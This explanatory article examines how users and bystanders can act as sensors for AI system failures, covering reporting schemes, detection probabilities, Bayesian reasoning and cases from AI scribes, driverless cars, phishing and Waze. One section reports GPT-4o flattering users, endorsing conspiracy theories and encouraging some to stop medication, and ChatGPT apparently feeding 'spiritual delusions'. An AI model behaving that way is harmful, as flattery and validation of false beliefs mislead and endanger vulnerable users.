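# Users and bystanders as sensors for AI system failures

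## What it means to use people as sensors

An AI system can fail without its operator noticing, and users or bystanders are often the first to see the failure. Some organisations collect what these people notice and treat it as data about the system, as an engineer treats instrument readings. The idea is older than AI. Patients and doctors report side effects of vaccines, and pilots report near misses.

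In the spring of 2026, users found a fault of this sort in Claude Code, a program in which Anthropic's Claude models write software. Anthropic had shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made the program clear it again at every later turn, so it gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change had passed code reviews, automated tests and the staff's own use of the product, and the company's evaluations did not at first reproduce what users described. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made the fix possible.

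### Reporters, users and bystanders

A *reporter* is an untrained person who tells a system or its operator that something seems wrong. The *operator* is the organisation that runs the system and can change or stop it. A *user* is a reporter who is using the system, such as a passenger in a driverless car or a person chatting with a model. A *bystander* is a reporter who is affected by the system, or sees it at work, without using it. Robotics researchers use "bystander" more narrowly. *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (2023), a review of how robots signal their movements, defines a bystander as someone who shares neither task nor goal with the robot but occupies part of its workspace. The wider definition used here also includes a patient whose appointment an AI program writes up, even though the patient shares no workspace with a robot.

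"Untrained" means untrained in the AI system. A physician who complains that the program wrote down the wrong dose may be an expert on the drug but know nothing about the program.

California's rules for driverless cars distinguish quite sharply between a user and a professional observer. Under the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, finalised in April 2026 as part of a wider revision that Inside Global Tech describes, a test driver sits in the driver's seat, watches the road, supervises the automation and stands ready to take over at once. A passenger "has no role in the operation of that vehicle" while the automation drives, beyond summoning the car and entering a destination. The state's earlier rules, in California Code of Regulations' *Autonomous Vehicle Test Driver Training Program*, also required manufacturers to train their test drivers. The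 difference matters most when nobody reports anything. If a test driver reports no problems for an hour, that is some evidence that the car drove well, because reporting them is the driver's job, but the same silence from a passenger is weak evidence because the passenger may have been asleep.

Paid testers and security researchers also find faults, but they go looking for them. For *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) paid crowdworkers to describe photographs on which a model had failed to tell whether a person was wearing glasses. Those workers were shown the failures and earned money for each description, whereas a user runs into a failure while doing something else and uses their own time to report it. Security researchers know things that users don't, such as how to reproduce a fault and which version of a model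 they tested. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who propose a common reporting form in *FLARE-AI*, want reports from both groups because they think developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, particularly when people use a system in settings its makers never considered. Some existing forms suit specialists better, such as the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which has 53 fields.

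### Aggregated individual reporting

The fullest account of how to turn such reports into knowledge about a system comes from Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. Their framework has three parts:

1. *Individual reports.* People whom a particular system affects describe specific experiences they have had with it.
2. *Aggregation over time.* Whoever administers the scheme combines the reports to work out, in some detail, how the system behaves.
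3. *Action that depends on the result.* Certain findings lead the administrator to do something: withdraw a model version, change the rules for using it, start a legal case.

For example, physicians at a hospital might use an AI scribe, a program that listens to an appointment and drafts the medical note, and comment on the notes it gets wrong. When the hospital groups these comments, it might discover that the scribe tends to make mistakes about medicines that patients take on a schedule. The hospital then has enough evidence to tell the vendor and warn its clinicians, which no single comment would have provided.

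The definition is deliberately broad, but it excludes most of the prominent systems that now gather reports about AI or monitor it after release. Bug bounties pay outsiders to find flaws, which are usually fixed individually. Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, mostly happens before release and relies on groups the developer has picked. Public databases of AI incidents collect news events about any AI system, so their totals reflect the news more than any one system. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no public scheme in mainstream use that meets their full definition for an AI system. Their working example is VAERS, the American vaccine-reporting system.

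The same framework distinguishes schemes by who runs them. An operator that collects reports about its own product has the most information, because it knows what it changed and when, and it can fix the problems it finds. It can also set the scope to exclude awkward reports, or ignore the results. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a small developer-side scheme for Hyperscribe, an AI agent inside an electronic health record. Over about three months, clinicians left 107 comments during real patient encounters, and the project team linked each comment to a record of its investigation. Some comments led to changes in the prompt or code, while others turned out to describe intended behaviour.

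A client organisation cannot change the product itself, but it decides how its own staff use it and can influence the vendor as a customer. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied feedback of this kind across 50,123 appointments in a large American hospital system.

Outsiders that collect reports, such as governments, charities and websites, see little beyond those reports and cannot change the system, so they exert influence through the press, the courts or regulation. Downdetector, a site where the public reports that an online service is not working, shows how many reports an outsider can collect. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), Downdetector's owner, Ookla, analysed 3.72 million American reports about four AI assistants and two cloud services, made between January 2025 and April 2026. When a government runs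 the scheme, the law typically requires companies to report but only permits the public to do so, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

### Immediate warnings and pooled evidence

Aggregating reports takes time, and some reports are useful only if someone acts on them immediately. A passenger who says that the car is about to drive over a fire hose is giving an *immediate warning*, a report of a hazard that is present now. The recipient has to respond within seconds, before anyone can establish whether the passenger is right. The California DMV applies similar reasoning to whole fleets when it defines an "imminent hazard" as one likely to cause severe injury unless operations are stopped or reduced "before an investigation of the risk can be completed".

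A warning like this is useful only if the channel is open at that moment and leads to someone or something that can intervene. A feedback form that an analyst reads days later is too slow. The California rules describe one suitable recipient, the remote assistant, who is a person outside the vehicle. The assistant can advise the vehicle when it meets a situation it cannot manage, or can alert the automated driving system that it needs to fall back to a "minimal risk condition", which means a stable stop.

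*Pooled evidence* is a body of reports, collected over days or weeks, that together point to a recurring fault. A single report is seldom enough to establish one. Cabrera and colleagues contrast this with ordinary software, where one good bug report can be enough because it often includes a trace of the code that failed. An AI model leaves no such trace. One wrong answer may be a random error, so developers need many examples of the same failure before they can call it systematic.

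Nobody has to answer a pooled report within seconds, but each report must include enough detail for an analyst to compare it with others. The developers Longpre and colleagues consulted wanted to know the model, its version, how the person reached it (for example, through a website or another company's product) and the location. Most forms then in use had a field only for the model's name, or left the other details to an open text box. A passenger shouting at a car to stop will not provide these details and should not be required to.

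The same warning can stop a car today and, combined with similar warnings, lead to new software next month. These two responses need different rules. One warning has to be enough to stop a car, because waiting for ten matching reports would leave the first nine passengers at risk. Withdrawing the software from every car requires more evidence, since doing so after a single complaint would shut down the whole service.

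### Hits, false alarms and base rates

How much a report should change anyone's mind depends on how often people report when something is wrong and how often they report when nothing is. The same is true of a kitchen smoke alarm. Its *hit rate* is the chance that it sounds when there is a fire. Its *false alarm rate* is the chance that it sounds when there is no fire, perhaps because of burnt toast. The *base rate* is how often fires break out in such a kitchen, regardless of whether the alarm sounds. The hit rate divided by the false alarm rate is the *likelihood ratio*, the factor by which the sound of the alarm multiplies the odds of a fire.

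Suppose the alarm sounds in nearly every fire and on one in a hundred evenings without a fire. Its likelihood ratio is then about a hundred, which makes it a good alarm. But if a fire breaks out on only one evening in ten thousand, toast is still a much more likely cause when the alarm sounds. The household should check anyway, because looking takes a minute and a fire may destroy the house. An operator can reason the same way about an immediate warning that is probably mistaken, as long as the response requires few resources and does not create a danger of its own.

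With human reporters, the hit rate depends on whether the person notices the failure, recognises it as one, and takes the trouble to report it. In the hospital system that Dai, Huang and colleagues studied, fewer than one appointment in a hundred produced a written comment, and 415 of the 470 physicians never left one. Those physicians may still have met many errors, since it is easy to correct a note without leaving a comment. A low hit rate makes the absence of reports nearly uninformative, but it doesn't determine how informative a report is.

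False alarms from people are often honest misunderstandings. In the Hyperscribe study, for example, one clinician expected the program to fill in a field automatically when the design required a manual trigger. Reporting habits also vary widely between people. One cluster of 67 comments from the hospital concerned sleep medicine, and the researchers attributed it to a single sleep specialist who wrote often. They could conclude that the scribe had problems in that specialty, but not that it did worse there than elsewhere.

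Base rates are the biggest problem in counting reports. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes this problem in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, which draws on news stories. The monitor's monthly count has risen, but the rise combines growing media attention, growing use of AI and any change in the harm done per use. Ookla dealt with part of this problem by counting a disruption day only when reports about a service exceeded ten times that service's own median. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 such days among AI assistants in the first quarter of 2026. Some of those days could still reflect growth in its users, because the median covers the entire period back to January 2025.

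### Why people can add information

Using people as sensors is worth the effort only if they can report things that the machine and its operator don't already know. They can do this partly because they sense things the machine doesn't. A passenger can smell burning, which a camera can't detect. An AI scribe works from the sound of an appointment, and 37 of the hospital comments concerned statements that it had attributed to the wrong person or confusion about who was present. The physician, who was in the room, could see who was speaking.

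Context matters at least as much. The largest group of safety-related comments in the same study, 72 of them, dealt with medicines: misspelt names, wrong doses and missing instructions. A wrong dose in a fluent, well-formatted note can look plausible to anyone except the person who prescribed the drug. Shen and colleagues, in *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021), similarly argue that formal audits often have serious blind spots because some problems surface only in everyday use. Ordinary users bring knowledge of their own culture and work that a test designer may not have thought to include. An operator can hardly write tests for these "unknown unknowns", the failures it has not thought of.

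People also want different things from a system than its operator does. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, knowing from its own tests that this slightly reduced quality and greatly reduced waiting. Users disliked the tradeoff, and the company reversed the change a month later. More testing would not have helped much, because users and the company disagreed about whether quality or speed mattered more.

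A report can also give the operator access to evidence it could not otherwise examine. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published after an earlier series of faults in 2025, explained that the company's privacy controls limit when engineers may look at users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. This made it hard for the engineers to find the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults.

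Cabrera and colleagues concluded from interviews with ten AI practitioners that failure reports work best where people can understand a system's input and see its output directly. For example, anyone can tell whether a face in a photograph is wearing glasses. But someone refused a loan by a bank's algorithm sees only that one refusal, and cannot tell from it whether the algorithm treats similar applicants differently.

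A human report is also less useful when the person and the machine are likely to make the same mistake. Two sources are *conditionally independent* if, given the truth, an error by one does not change the probability of an error by the other. A passenger who smells smoke is nearly independent of the car's cameras, since something that misleads the passenger's sense of smell is unlikely to mislead a camera. But if the passenger and the cameras are looking through the same fog and neither detects anyone on the road, their agreement is weaker evidence that the road is empty than agreement between two independent observations would normally be.

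## What people notice and what they report

For most faults, an affected person has to be present when the fault shows, perceive it, recognise it as a fault, decide to report it and find somewhere to do so. For example, if an AI scribe writes the wrong medicine into a patient's notes, the patient has to open the note, read the line that contains the mistake and realise that the medicine is wrong before they can decide whether to report it.

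People drop out at every step. Imagine that half of the affected patients open their notes, 40% of those read the relevant line, a quarter of those readers realise that it is wrong, one in ten of them decides to say something, and one in five of those finds out how. The chance that any one affected patient makes a report, written q, is the product of these figures:

q = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001

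The numbers are invented, but they show how q, the hit rate of a single affected person, can fall to one in a thousand even though some people get past every step.

An operator often needs only one report to start looking. If a fault affects n people, and each of them reports independently with probability q, then each stays silent with probability 1 − q, and all of them stay silent with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of at least one report is therefore:

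1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 0.001, the chance of at least one report is about 95% for a fault that affects 3,000 people and about 0.5% for a fault that affects five.

Crowds are good at finding widespread faults but often miss rare or local ones. A fault that hits one user in 10,000 affects 3,000 people in a service with 30 million users, but only five in a service with 50,000. The smaller operator may never hear of a fault that the larger one would probably learn about. Better reporting tools can give the smaller operator only limited help, because each of the five affected users would need about a 45% chance of reporting the fault for the operator to have a 95% chance of receiving at least one report.

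The formula holds only if people decide independently, and it fails badly when they share a reason for not reporting. If the wrong medicine appears only in the notes of patients who cannot read the language, q is close to zero for all of them, and adding a thousand more such patients would hardly raise the chance of a report.

### What untrained people find

Users find faults that developers have looked for and missed. *Everyday algorithm auditing*, by Shen and colleagues, describes a product team that spent months removing gender and racial biases from an image-captioning system. After release, the team learned that the system was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches".

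One well-documented case began in September 2020, when a Twitter user posted a screenshot of a video call with a Black colleague to show that Zoom's software had failed to recognise the colleague's face. Twitter's software cropped wide pictures to the part it predicted people would look at, and it cut the colleague out of the preview. The user swapped the two people's positions and got the same result. Others ran their own tests. One put Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell at opposite ends of a long picture, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that McConnell's red tie might be the cause, so another user swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Twitter had tested the software for bias before using it. After the complaints, the company said it would rely less on the model for cropping and give users more control.

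These cases show that users can find serious faults, but not how often users miss them. Shen and colleagues collected 15 cases by starting from well-known examples and searching news and social media for more, so faults that nobody publicised were unlikely to be included. Some of the people who found the faults were also well trained. Latanya Sweeney, who noticed that Google's adverts linked her name to an arrest record, was a professor of government and technology. The small business owners who investigated Yelp's review filter are closer to ordinary users.

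Cabrera and colleagues tested whether ordinary people can describe a fault well enough for a developer to use the description. Their paid workers wrote 163 reports about the glasses-detecting model, which was more than 99% accurate overall, and 55 about a model that captioned pictures. The researchers also built a tool, Deblinder, that extracts key phrases from the reports and places phrases with similar meanings close together on a map. A developer can group related reports into a hypothesis, such as "the model misses clear frames", and test it on new or edited photographs.

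Ten AI practitioners tried Deblinder on the glasses reports. Seven suspected that the model struggled with thin, clear or rimless frames, five with dark or tinted lenses, and four with covered eyes. The researchers then retrained the model with 673 extra images that represented the most common of these problems. At almost every training set size, it performed better than a model retrained with 644 ordinary pictures of people with and without glasses, though the benefit shrank as the original training set grew.

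So people's descriptions can lead to improvements. But the researchers showed the workers the failures, so the workers skipped most of the steps that make q small. The workers' explanations were also guesses. If the model fails on several people with clear frames, the cause may be the frames or the glasses sitting low on each person's nose.

In *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 45 university students received a short introduction and then spent 40 minutes looking for harmful outputs from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Over the next three weeks, they could choose to discuss one another's findings online. They wrote 164 reports and tried about five sets of prompts for every report.

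Comparison helped the students recognise faults. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until they compared them with the pictures for "Indian people", which were of noticeably better quality. About three quarters of the reports involved this kind of comparison. Someone using an image generator for an ordinary task sees only the pictures they asked for, so they would probably miss such a difference.

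The students covered some subjects much better than others. Of the 205 labels they used to identify the group a fault affected, 37% concerned race and 32% gender. Nobody labelled a report with both education and disability, for example. The researchers' worked examples may have contributed to this imbalance. Students who read more examples reported more faults per prompt, but they often submitted close variations on what they had read.

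The researchers showed the reports to ten practitioners who evaluate generative AI at work. All ten found them useful, particularly the answers about why an output was harmful and to whom. However, the researchers and the crowdworkers who checked the reports found dozens of them hard to interpret. Deng and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the form did not ask how the image would be used, and an image that is harmless in a private joke may be harmful in a school textbook. Some practitioners also wanted a severity scale to help them decide which reports to deal with first, and practitioners expected the free-text answers to be difficult to analyse in larger numbers. The reports concerned a model outside the practitioners' own work, so their enthusiasm is weaker evidence of the reports' usefulness than a record of what they fixed would be.

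### How much goes unreported

None of these three studies can give a value for q, because that requires a count of the faults that nobody reported. Medicine has such counts because researchers can monitor a group of patients intensively, record every side effect they find, and check how many reached the official reporting scheme. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

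If 6% of affected people report a fault, it has to affect about 50 people before the chance of at least one report reaches 95%. I expect the reporting rate to be lower for most AI products, since the 6% figure comes from medicine, where the reports came largely from health professionals, who have an established scheme to report to.

Even serious harm often goes unreported. Hazell and Shakir found that in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, a median of 85% went unreported. Another review, *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national monitoring programme. It also cites a study at a single Australian centre, where staff had submitted reports for about 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. This gap suggests that local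 practice matters a great deal, although the two studies also differ in other ways.

In *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023) found only 13 studies on why patients don't report side effects. The most common reason, cited in ten studies, was ignorance: patients did not recognise a side effect, or did not know that they could report it or how. In six studies, patients assumed that any drug on the market must be safe or that its serious side effects were already known, and in six, they said that reporting took too much time or effort. Others thought it was the doctor's job, or had heard nothing back after an earlier report.

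An operator can address most of these reasons by explaining what counts as a fault, making reporting quicker and telling people what happened to their reports. The belief that somebody competent must already know about the fault is harder to change, and it may be common among users of AI products made by large companies.

### The Kegworth crash

On 8 January 1989 a British Midland Boeing 737 took off from London for Belfast. Thirteen minutes later, according to Aerossurance's *British Midland Boeing 737-400 G-OBME Fatal Accident, Kegworth 8 January 1989*, part of a fan blade broke off in the left engine, and the aircraft began to shake. The pilots shut down the right-hand engine by mistake. The aircraft crashed near the village of Kegworth, just short of the runway at East Midlands Airport, and 47 people died.

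Calder (2019), in *Kegworth*, recounts that many people in the cabin, including three of the cabin crew, had seen flames coming from the left engine, but nobody told the pilots. The captain had even announced to the passengers that he had shut down the right engine. According to *B734, vicinity East Midlands UK, 1989*, an account of the accident, the three crew members later said they had not heard him mention the right engine.

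If thirty witnesses had each had an independent one-in-ten chance of speaking up, there would have been about a 96% chance of the pilots hearing from at least one. But their decisions were probably not independent. Passengers who noticed the contradiction could all have reasoned that the captain had instruments and training and must know which engine was on fire. They might also have doubted their own sense of left and right, or expected the crew to deal with it. The crew members who missed the reference to the right engine had no contradiction to report. They had seen a fire and knew the pilots were already dealing with an engine problem.

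People in the cabin noticed the fault but did not know that the pilots had misunderstood it. Users of an AI system are often in the same position, because they can see that something is wrong but do not know what the operator believes about it. If the operator publishes a list of known problems, users can see when theirs is missing.

### Who reports and who does not

Reporting rates also differ between groups of people, so an operator that counts complaints may misjudge where its system fails. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, measured these differences among New Yorkers who report damaged or dangerous street trees to the city. They used repeated reports of the same problem to estimate how long each kind of problem goes unreported.

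| Problem with a tree of average size | Estimated wait in Manhattan | Estimated wait in Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or pavement problem, tree in fair condition | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

Residents reported hazards soonest. They took months to report problems with tree roots, probably because roots are often underground, where few people can see them. But for each kind of problem, people in Queens took about twice as long to report it as people in Manhattan, and some smaller areas differed by a factor of three.

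Part of the explanation is the number of people who pass each tree. Densely populated areas had higher reporting rates, as the formula would predict even if q were the same everywhere. However, areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents also had higher rates, and adjusting for density hardly changed these associations. Data from Chicago also showed large differences between neighbourhoods, although some of the demographic patterns were different. Costa and colleagues found a similar pattern among patients, with better-educated people more likely to report side effects in all three studies that linked reporting to education.

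Reporting delays add to the time the city takes to respond. For trees in the highest risk category, the median time from the start of a problem to its repair was about two days in Manhattan and 14 days in Queens. People in the Bronx reported problems quickly but waited a long time for repairs, so faster reporting alone would not have been enough to get problems fixed quickly.

An AI company that fixes the most-reported faults first would tend to favour the users who complain most readily. If a speech recogniser fails equally often for two groups, but one group reports failures at three times the rate, the company will receive three times as many complaints from that group and could easily conclude that the other has fewer problems. The company can correct for this, but it cannot tell from a raw count of complaints that it needs to.

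### Faults that make good posts

Many people who notice a fault post about it publicly and never contact the operator. This way they don't have to find a reporting channel, but the faults that get attention tend to be the ones other people enjoy sharing.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users began to complain that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. The model endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. Dai and colleagues, who proposed aggregated individual reporting, think Twitter's likes and reposts helped by crudely adding up the complaints. The fault was well suited to Twitter because it seemed to affect everyone, so each user could produce an example, and the examples were often funny or shocking.

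Around the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises in which ChatGPT appeared to have encouraged "spiritual delusions". Many of these cases had been going on for weeks, so the April update could not fully explain them. National publications covered the stories, but OpenAI had not published a response comparable to the one about flattery by June 2025, when Dai and colleagues wrote their paper. Dai and colleagues suggest that long personal accounts on Reddit, and the articles based on them, were less convincing evidence of a systematic fault than thousands of similar posts.

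This comparison can't establish that the choice of website made the difference. OpenAI could undo the flattery by restoring an earlier version of the model, but delusions had no such simple fix, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. I think recognition also matters here. Someone who believes what a chatbot has told them about a spiritual mission doesn't see a fault to report. The first person to recognise the problem may be a bystander, such as a partner or parent, who has seen the change in behaviour but perhaps not the conversation, and for whom a feedback button inside the chatbot is no use.

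Twitter users have also responded very differently to similar faults. In January 2019, more than a year and a half before the complaints about race, a user noticed that the same cropping software had cut off the heads of two women in a picture and kept those of two men. Very few people joined in, and the complaint had little effect. Shen and colleagues note that the users who started the two discussions had similarly large followings. They suggest several explanations, including the prominence of Black Lives Matter in 2020, but leave the question open.

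Complaints with stronger evidence don't reliably get more attention either. Business owners on Yelp suspected that the site hid good reviews of companies that refused to buy advertising. They attracted wide publicity and filed hundreds of lawsuits, but never proved it. Booking.com users discovered that a hotel given the lowest mark in every category still scored 2.5 out of 10. Anyone could check this, but it received little publicity. Users couldn't talk to one another on the site, so each tested the ratings alone and put a warning in a hotel review.

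Public attention can influence what developers fix even when they have a private reporting system. In the WeAudit study, several practitioners said they would prioritize reports that had surprised other users. One explained that this showed "people will react to this if someone posts this on Twitter". Prioritizing reports this way is sensible for avoiding bad publicity, but faults that attract little attention can do just as much harm.

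### Choosing a channel

An operator can make reporting easier at several of the five steps, and different channels help with different steps. Dai and colleagues leave the question of which channel works best to future research, so the comparison below is mostly reasoning from the steps.

| Channel | Where it should help | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Button that is always visible | Finding a channel while the fault is still on the screen | Gives little detail, and only people who have already recognised a fault will press it |
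| Prompt after use | Recognising a fault and deciding to mention it | Comes too late for an immediate warning, and people may learn to dismiss it |
| Form | Describing the fault in enough detail to investigate | Takes effort, so many people will give up |
| Voice call | Reporting a hazard at once and answering follow-up questions | Needs someone to answer, and some people will be reluctant to call |

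A button raises q mainly for people who would otherwise have given up looking for somewhere to complain. A prompt also reaches people who had not thought of complaining, so the absence of a complaint is more informative. An operator learns more from a hundred patients who each answered "no" when asked whether their note contained a mistake than from a hundred who never pressed a button.

How much detail to ask for is a harder choice. Cabrera and colleagues tried asking for short labels but found they needed full sentences to capture what was happening in a picture. The WeAudit form had separate questions about what the user saw, why it might be harmful and what a corrected output would look like, and 31 of the 45 students said this structure helped them. But those students were taking part in an organised session, and someone using an image generator to finish a presentation will probably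 not answer several questions about its output. A reasonable compromise is a button that lets the user report the problem in one sentence, attaches the relevant output with the user's permission, and then offers the longer form as an option.

In a voice call, the person receiving an immediate warning can ask for missing details, but how much this helps depends on what they ask. At Kegworth, after the pilots had shut down the engine, the captain asked the senior cabin crew member a yes-or-no question about smoke, and the crew member confirmed that there had been some. About a minute later, the same crew member called to say that the passengers were panicking. An open question, such as "What can people see back there?", might have led them to discuss the burning left engine.

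## How much a single report proves

An operator that receives a report wants to know how likely a failure is now that somebody has reported one. Bayes' rule answers this with the three quantities from the smoke alarm example: the base rate, the hit rate and the false alarm rate. The rule is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not. A chance of 1 in 10,000, for example, is the same as odds of 1 to 9,999. The rule is:

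odds after the report = odds before the report × (hit rate ÷ false alarm rate)

Suppose a driverless car misses a hazard in one of every 10,000 situations. A passenger reports 30% of the missed hazards and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the other situations. The likelihood ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.001 = 300, so one report raises the odds of a missed hazard from 1:9,999 to 300:9,999, or a probability of about 3%.

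In a million situations, the car misses 100 hazards and the passenger reports 30 of them. The passenger also reports just 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless situations, but that adds about 1,000 false alarms, so only 30 of the 1,030 reports, or about 3%, are correct. A car that slowed down for every report would slow down unnecessarily about 33 times for each real hazard reported. That may be acceptable for slowing down, but not for an emergency stop on a motorway.

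A second, independent report multiplies the odds by 300 again, making them 90,000 to 9,999, or about a 90% chance of a hazard. The calculation can also include the car's own sensor readings as another factor.

A passenger's silence is also evidence, though much weaker than a report. It multiplies the odds of a hazard by 0.7 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.7. If one of three passengers reports a hazard and the other two say nothing, the chance that the hazard is real is about 1.5% instead of 3%, assuming all three have the same hit and false alarm rates and decide independently whether to report.

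### Two people looking at the same puddle

The 90% figure is correct only if the two reports are conditionally independent. Suppose a passenger mistakes a shallow, dark puddle for a deep hole in the road and reports it. The passenger in the next seat sees the same dark patch from almost the same angle, and so will probably make the same mistake.

The 0.1% false alarm rate is an average over all harmless situations, most of which look harmless. For the second report, the operator needs the false alarm rate in harmless situations that have already misled one passenger, and that rate may be far higher. The table shows the results if the second passenger's hit rate stays at 30%.

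| Chance that the second passenger also reports a harmless puddle | Chance of a real hazard after both reports |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 90% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 30% | 3% |

In the last row, the second passenger is as likely to report a puddle as a hole, so the second report adds nothing. The second passenger may also be more likely to report a real hole that the first has reported, but this helps only a little. If the second passenger reported 60% of such holes, the 8% in the third row would rise to 15%.

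In *Assessing Trustworthiness of Crowdsourced Flood Incident Reports using Waze Data*, Praharaj, Zahura and colleagues (2021) studied flood reports from Waze, a navigation app in which drivers report crashes, floods and other problems to one another. They built a statistical model from 140 cases in Norfolk, Virginia, half flooded and half presumed dry, and used it to judge 697 Waze flood reports. The model rated 502 (72%) as trustworthy. Of the reports it rated trustworthy, 8% were the only report in their part of the day, compared with 39% of those it rated untrustworthy.

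Closeness to other reports was one of the model's inputs, which partly explains why drivers appear more reliable here when several of them agree. The model would also rate a cluster of reports as credible if the drivers had all misjudged the same wet patch. A second report is stronger evidence if it comes from someone who saw the road from a different place, such as a pedestrian across the road, and who hasn't heard about the first.

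### Phishing reports at a large company

Few AI operators publish how often their users' reports are correct, but there are good figures for phishing, in which an email tries to trick people into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a study that ETH Zurich researchers ran with a company of more than 56,000 people. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails, at random times, to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees and gave them a button in their email program for reporting suspicious emails. The employees knew that the company sometimes ran such exercises but not that they were in a study. Another 6,300 employees had the button but were not in the experiment, and together the two groups reported 18,476 emails.

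The researchers put the accuracy of the reports at 68%, or 79% if reporting spam counts as correct. However, over 11,000 of the reported emails were the company's own phishing simulations. Of the 7,191 other reported emails, 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters. That leaves 1,289, so only about 18% of the reports about real emails were correct if reporting spam doesn't count.

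*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) gives a newer and even lower figure. The trial, at Microsoft, used 93 randomly selected emails that employees had reported, and experts found that 11 of them (12%) were malicious. The sample is small, but it suggests that 18% was not unusually low.

The reports were useful despite the many false alarms. In the last five months of the ETH study, employees reported real phishing emails 918 times. The researchers searched for similar messages and linked these reports to 252 large campaigns, which together included 28,830 emails to the company.

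Employees reported only about 9% of the simulated emails, although those who used computers frequently for varied work reported 22%. In a more recent study, *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), employees reported 5.62% of 192,840 simulated phishing emails.

People can recognise far more phishing than this when asked to look for it. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), participants sorted synthetic emails and labelled 74.7% of the phishing emails and 11.2% of the legitimate ones as phishing. They were about 6.7 times as likely to label an email as phishing if it was phishing than if it was legitimate, a figure called the likelihood ratio. If half of all emails were phishing, 87% of their warnings would be correct, but if one in a hundred were, only 6% would be. The ETH study can't provide a likelihood ratio for ordinary work because nobody counted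 the legitimate emails that employees received and correctly didn't report.

A correct report can also contain wrong details. The company's form had a checkbox for employees who had opened the attachment or followed the link. In 13% of the reports about simulated emails, employees ticked it although they had done neither.

About 10% of reports came within five minutes of the email's delivery, 20% within 15 minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues never sent the same email to thousands of people at once, so they estimated how soon a company would hear of a real campaign. They calculated that if 100 employees received the same phishing email, between 8 and 25 would report it, one of them within five minutes "with high probability".

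The lower end of that range doesn't really support the claim. If each of eight reports has an independent 10% chance of arriving within five minutes, the chance that at least one does is only 57%, compared with 93% for 25 reports. Waiting half an hour makes the company much safer, because even with eight reports the chance that at least one has arrived by then is about 94%.

The daily share of simulated emails that employees reported stayed roughly constant over the 15 months, and the researchers found no significant "reporting fatigue". But employees received only about one simulated email every two months, and 90% of the people who reported anything reported six emails or fewer. A chatbot that asks for feedback every day could easily tire people more.

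Employees who heard from the company that they had correctly reported a malicious email later reported more than others. Lain and colleagues took this as evidence that positive feedback encourages reporting. It may, but their comparison group included people who could have received positive feedback but had reported only legitimate emails. Some of the difference may therefore have existed before anyone received feedback.

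### Drivers and content flaggers

Waze reports are a clearer example of how the base rate affects accuracy. *Evaluation of Crowdsourced Data on Unplowed Roads* (Goodall, 2023) compared 853 Waze reports of unploughed roads in Virginia with snow records from the winter of 2019–20. Overall, 81% of the reports came from places where there was probably snow. The share was 99% (519 of 523) on 7 January, the day of the only significant storm, and 52% on all other days combined.

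False reports arrived at a fairly steady rate of about two a day whether or not it snowed. The storm on 7 January added hundreds of true ones, so the share of true reports rose without drivers becoming more careful. Even the 99% is a generous measure of accuracy, since Goodall could check only whether there was snow nearby, not whether a plough had already cleared the road.

Crash reports seem much less accurate. *Developing a Prediction Model for Real-Time Incident Detection Leveraging User-Oriented Participatory Sensing* (2025) compared 119,481 Waze crash alerts from New Jersey between 2021 and 2023 with police records. Only 15.6% matched a recorded crash within a quarter of a mile and one hour. But the police often don't record minor crashes, so many of the unmatched alerts may have been true.

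Older US Department of Transportation figures from three states suggest that whether a user's report matches an official record depends heavily on how closely officials monitor the area. State logs included 40% of the crashes that Waze users reported on freeways and ramps, but only 12% of those on smaller roads. Less monitoring of the smaller roads is a more plausible explanation for this gap than drivers inventing crashes so much more often there.

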